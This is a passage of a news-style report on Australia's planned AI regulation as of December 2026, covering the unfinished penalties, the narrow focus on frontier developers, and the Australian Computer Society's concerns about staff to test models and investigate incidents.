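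None of this was law by early December 2026. The government had not set the penalties, and it had agreed only to consider the new offence. It also had not published the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

The planned regulator would be stronger than the AI Safety Commissioner Santow proposed in 2019, but it would cover much less. The announced rules concern a few developers and the dangers of their most capable models. They would not help someone denied a loan by a lender's ordinary scoring software because of where they live.

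Enforcement would also require skilled people. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked the government to set clear requirements for those who test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. Its chief executive asked where those people were in the government's plan.
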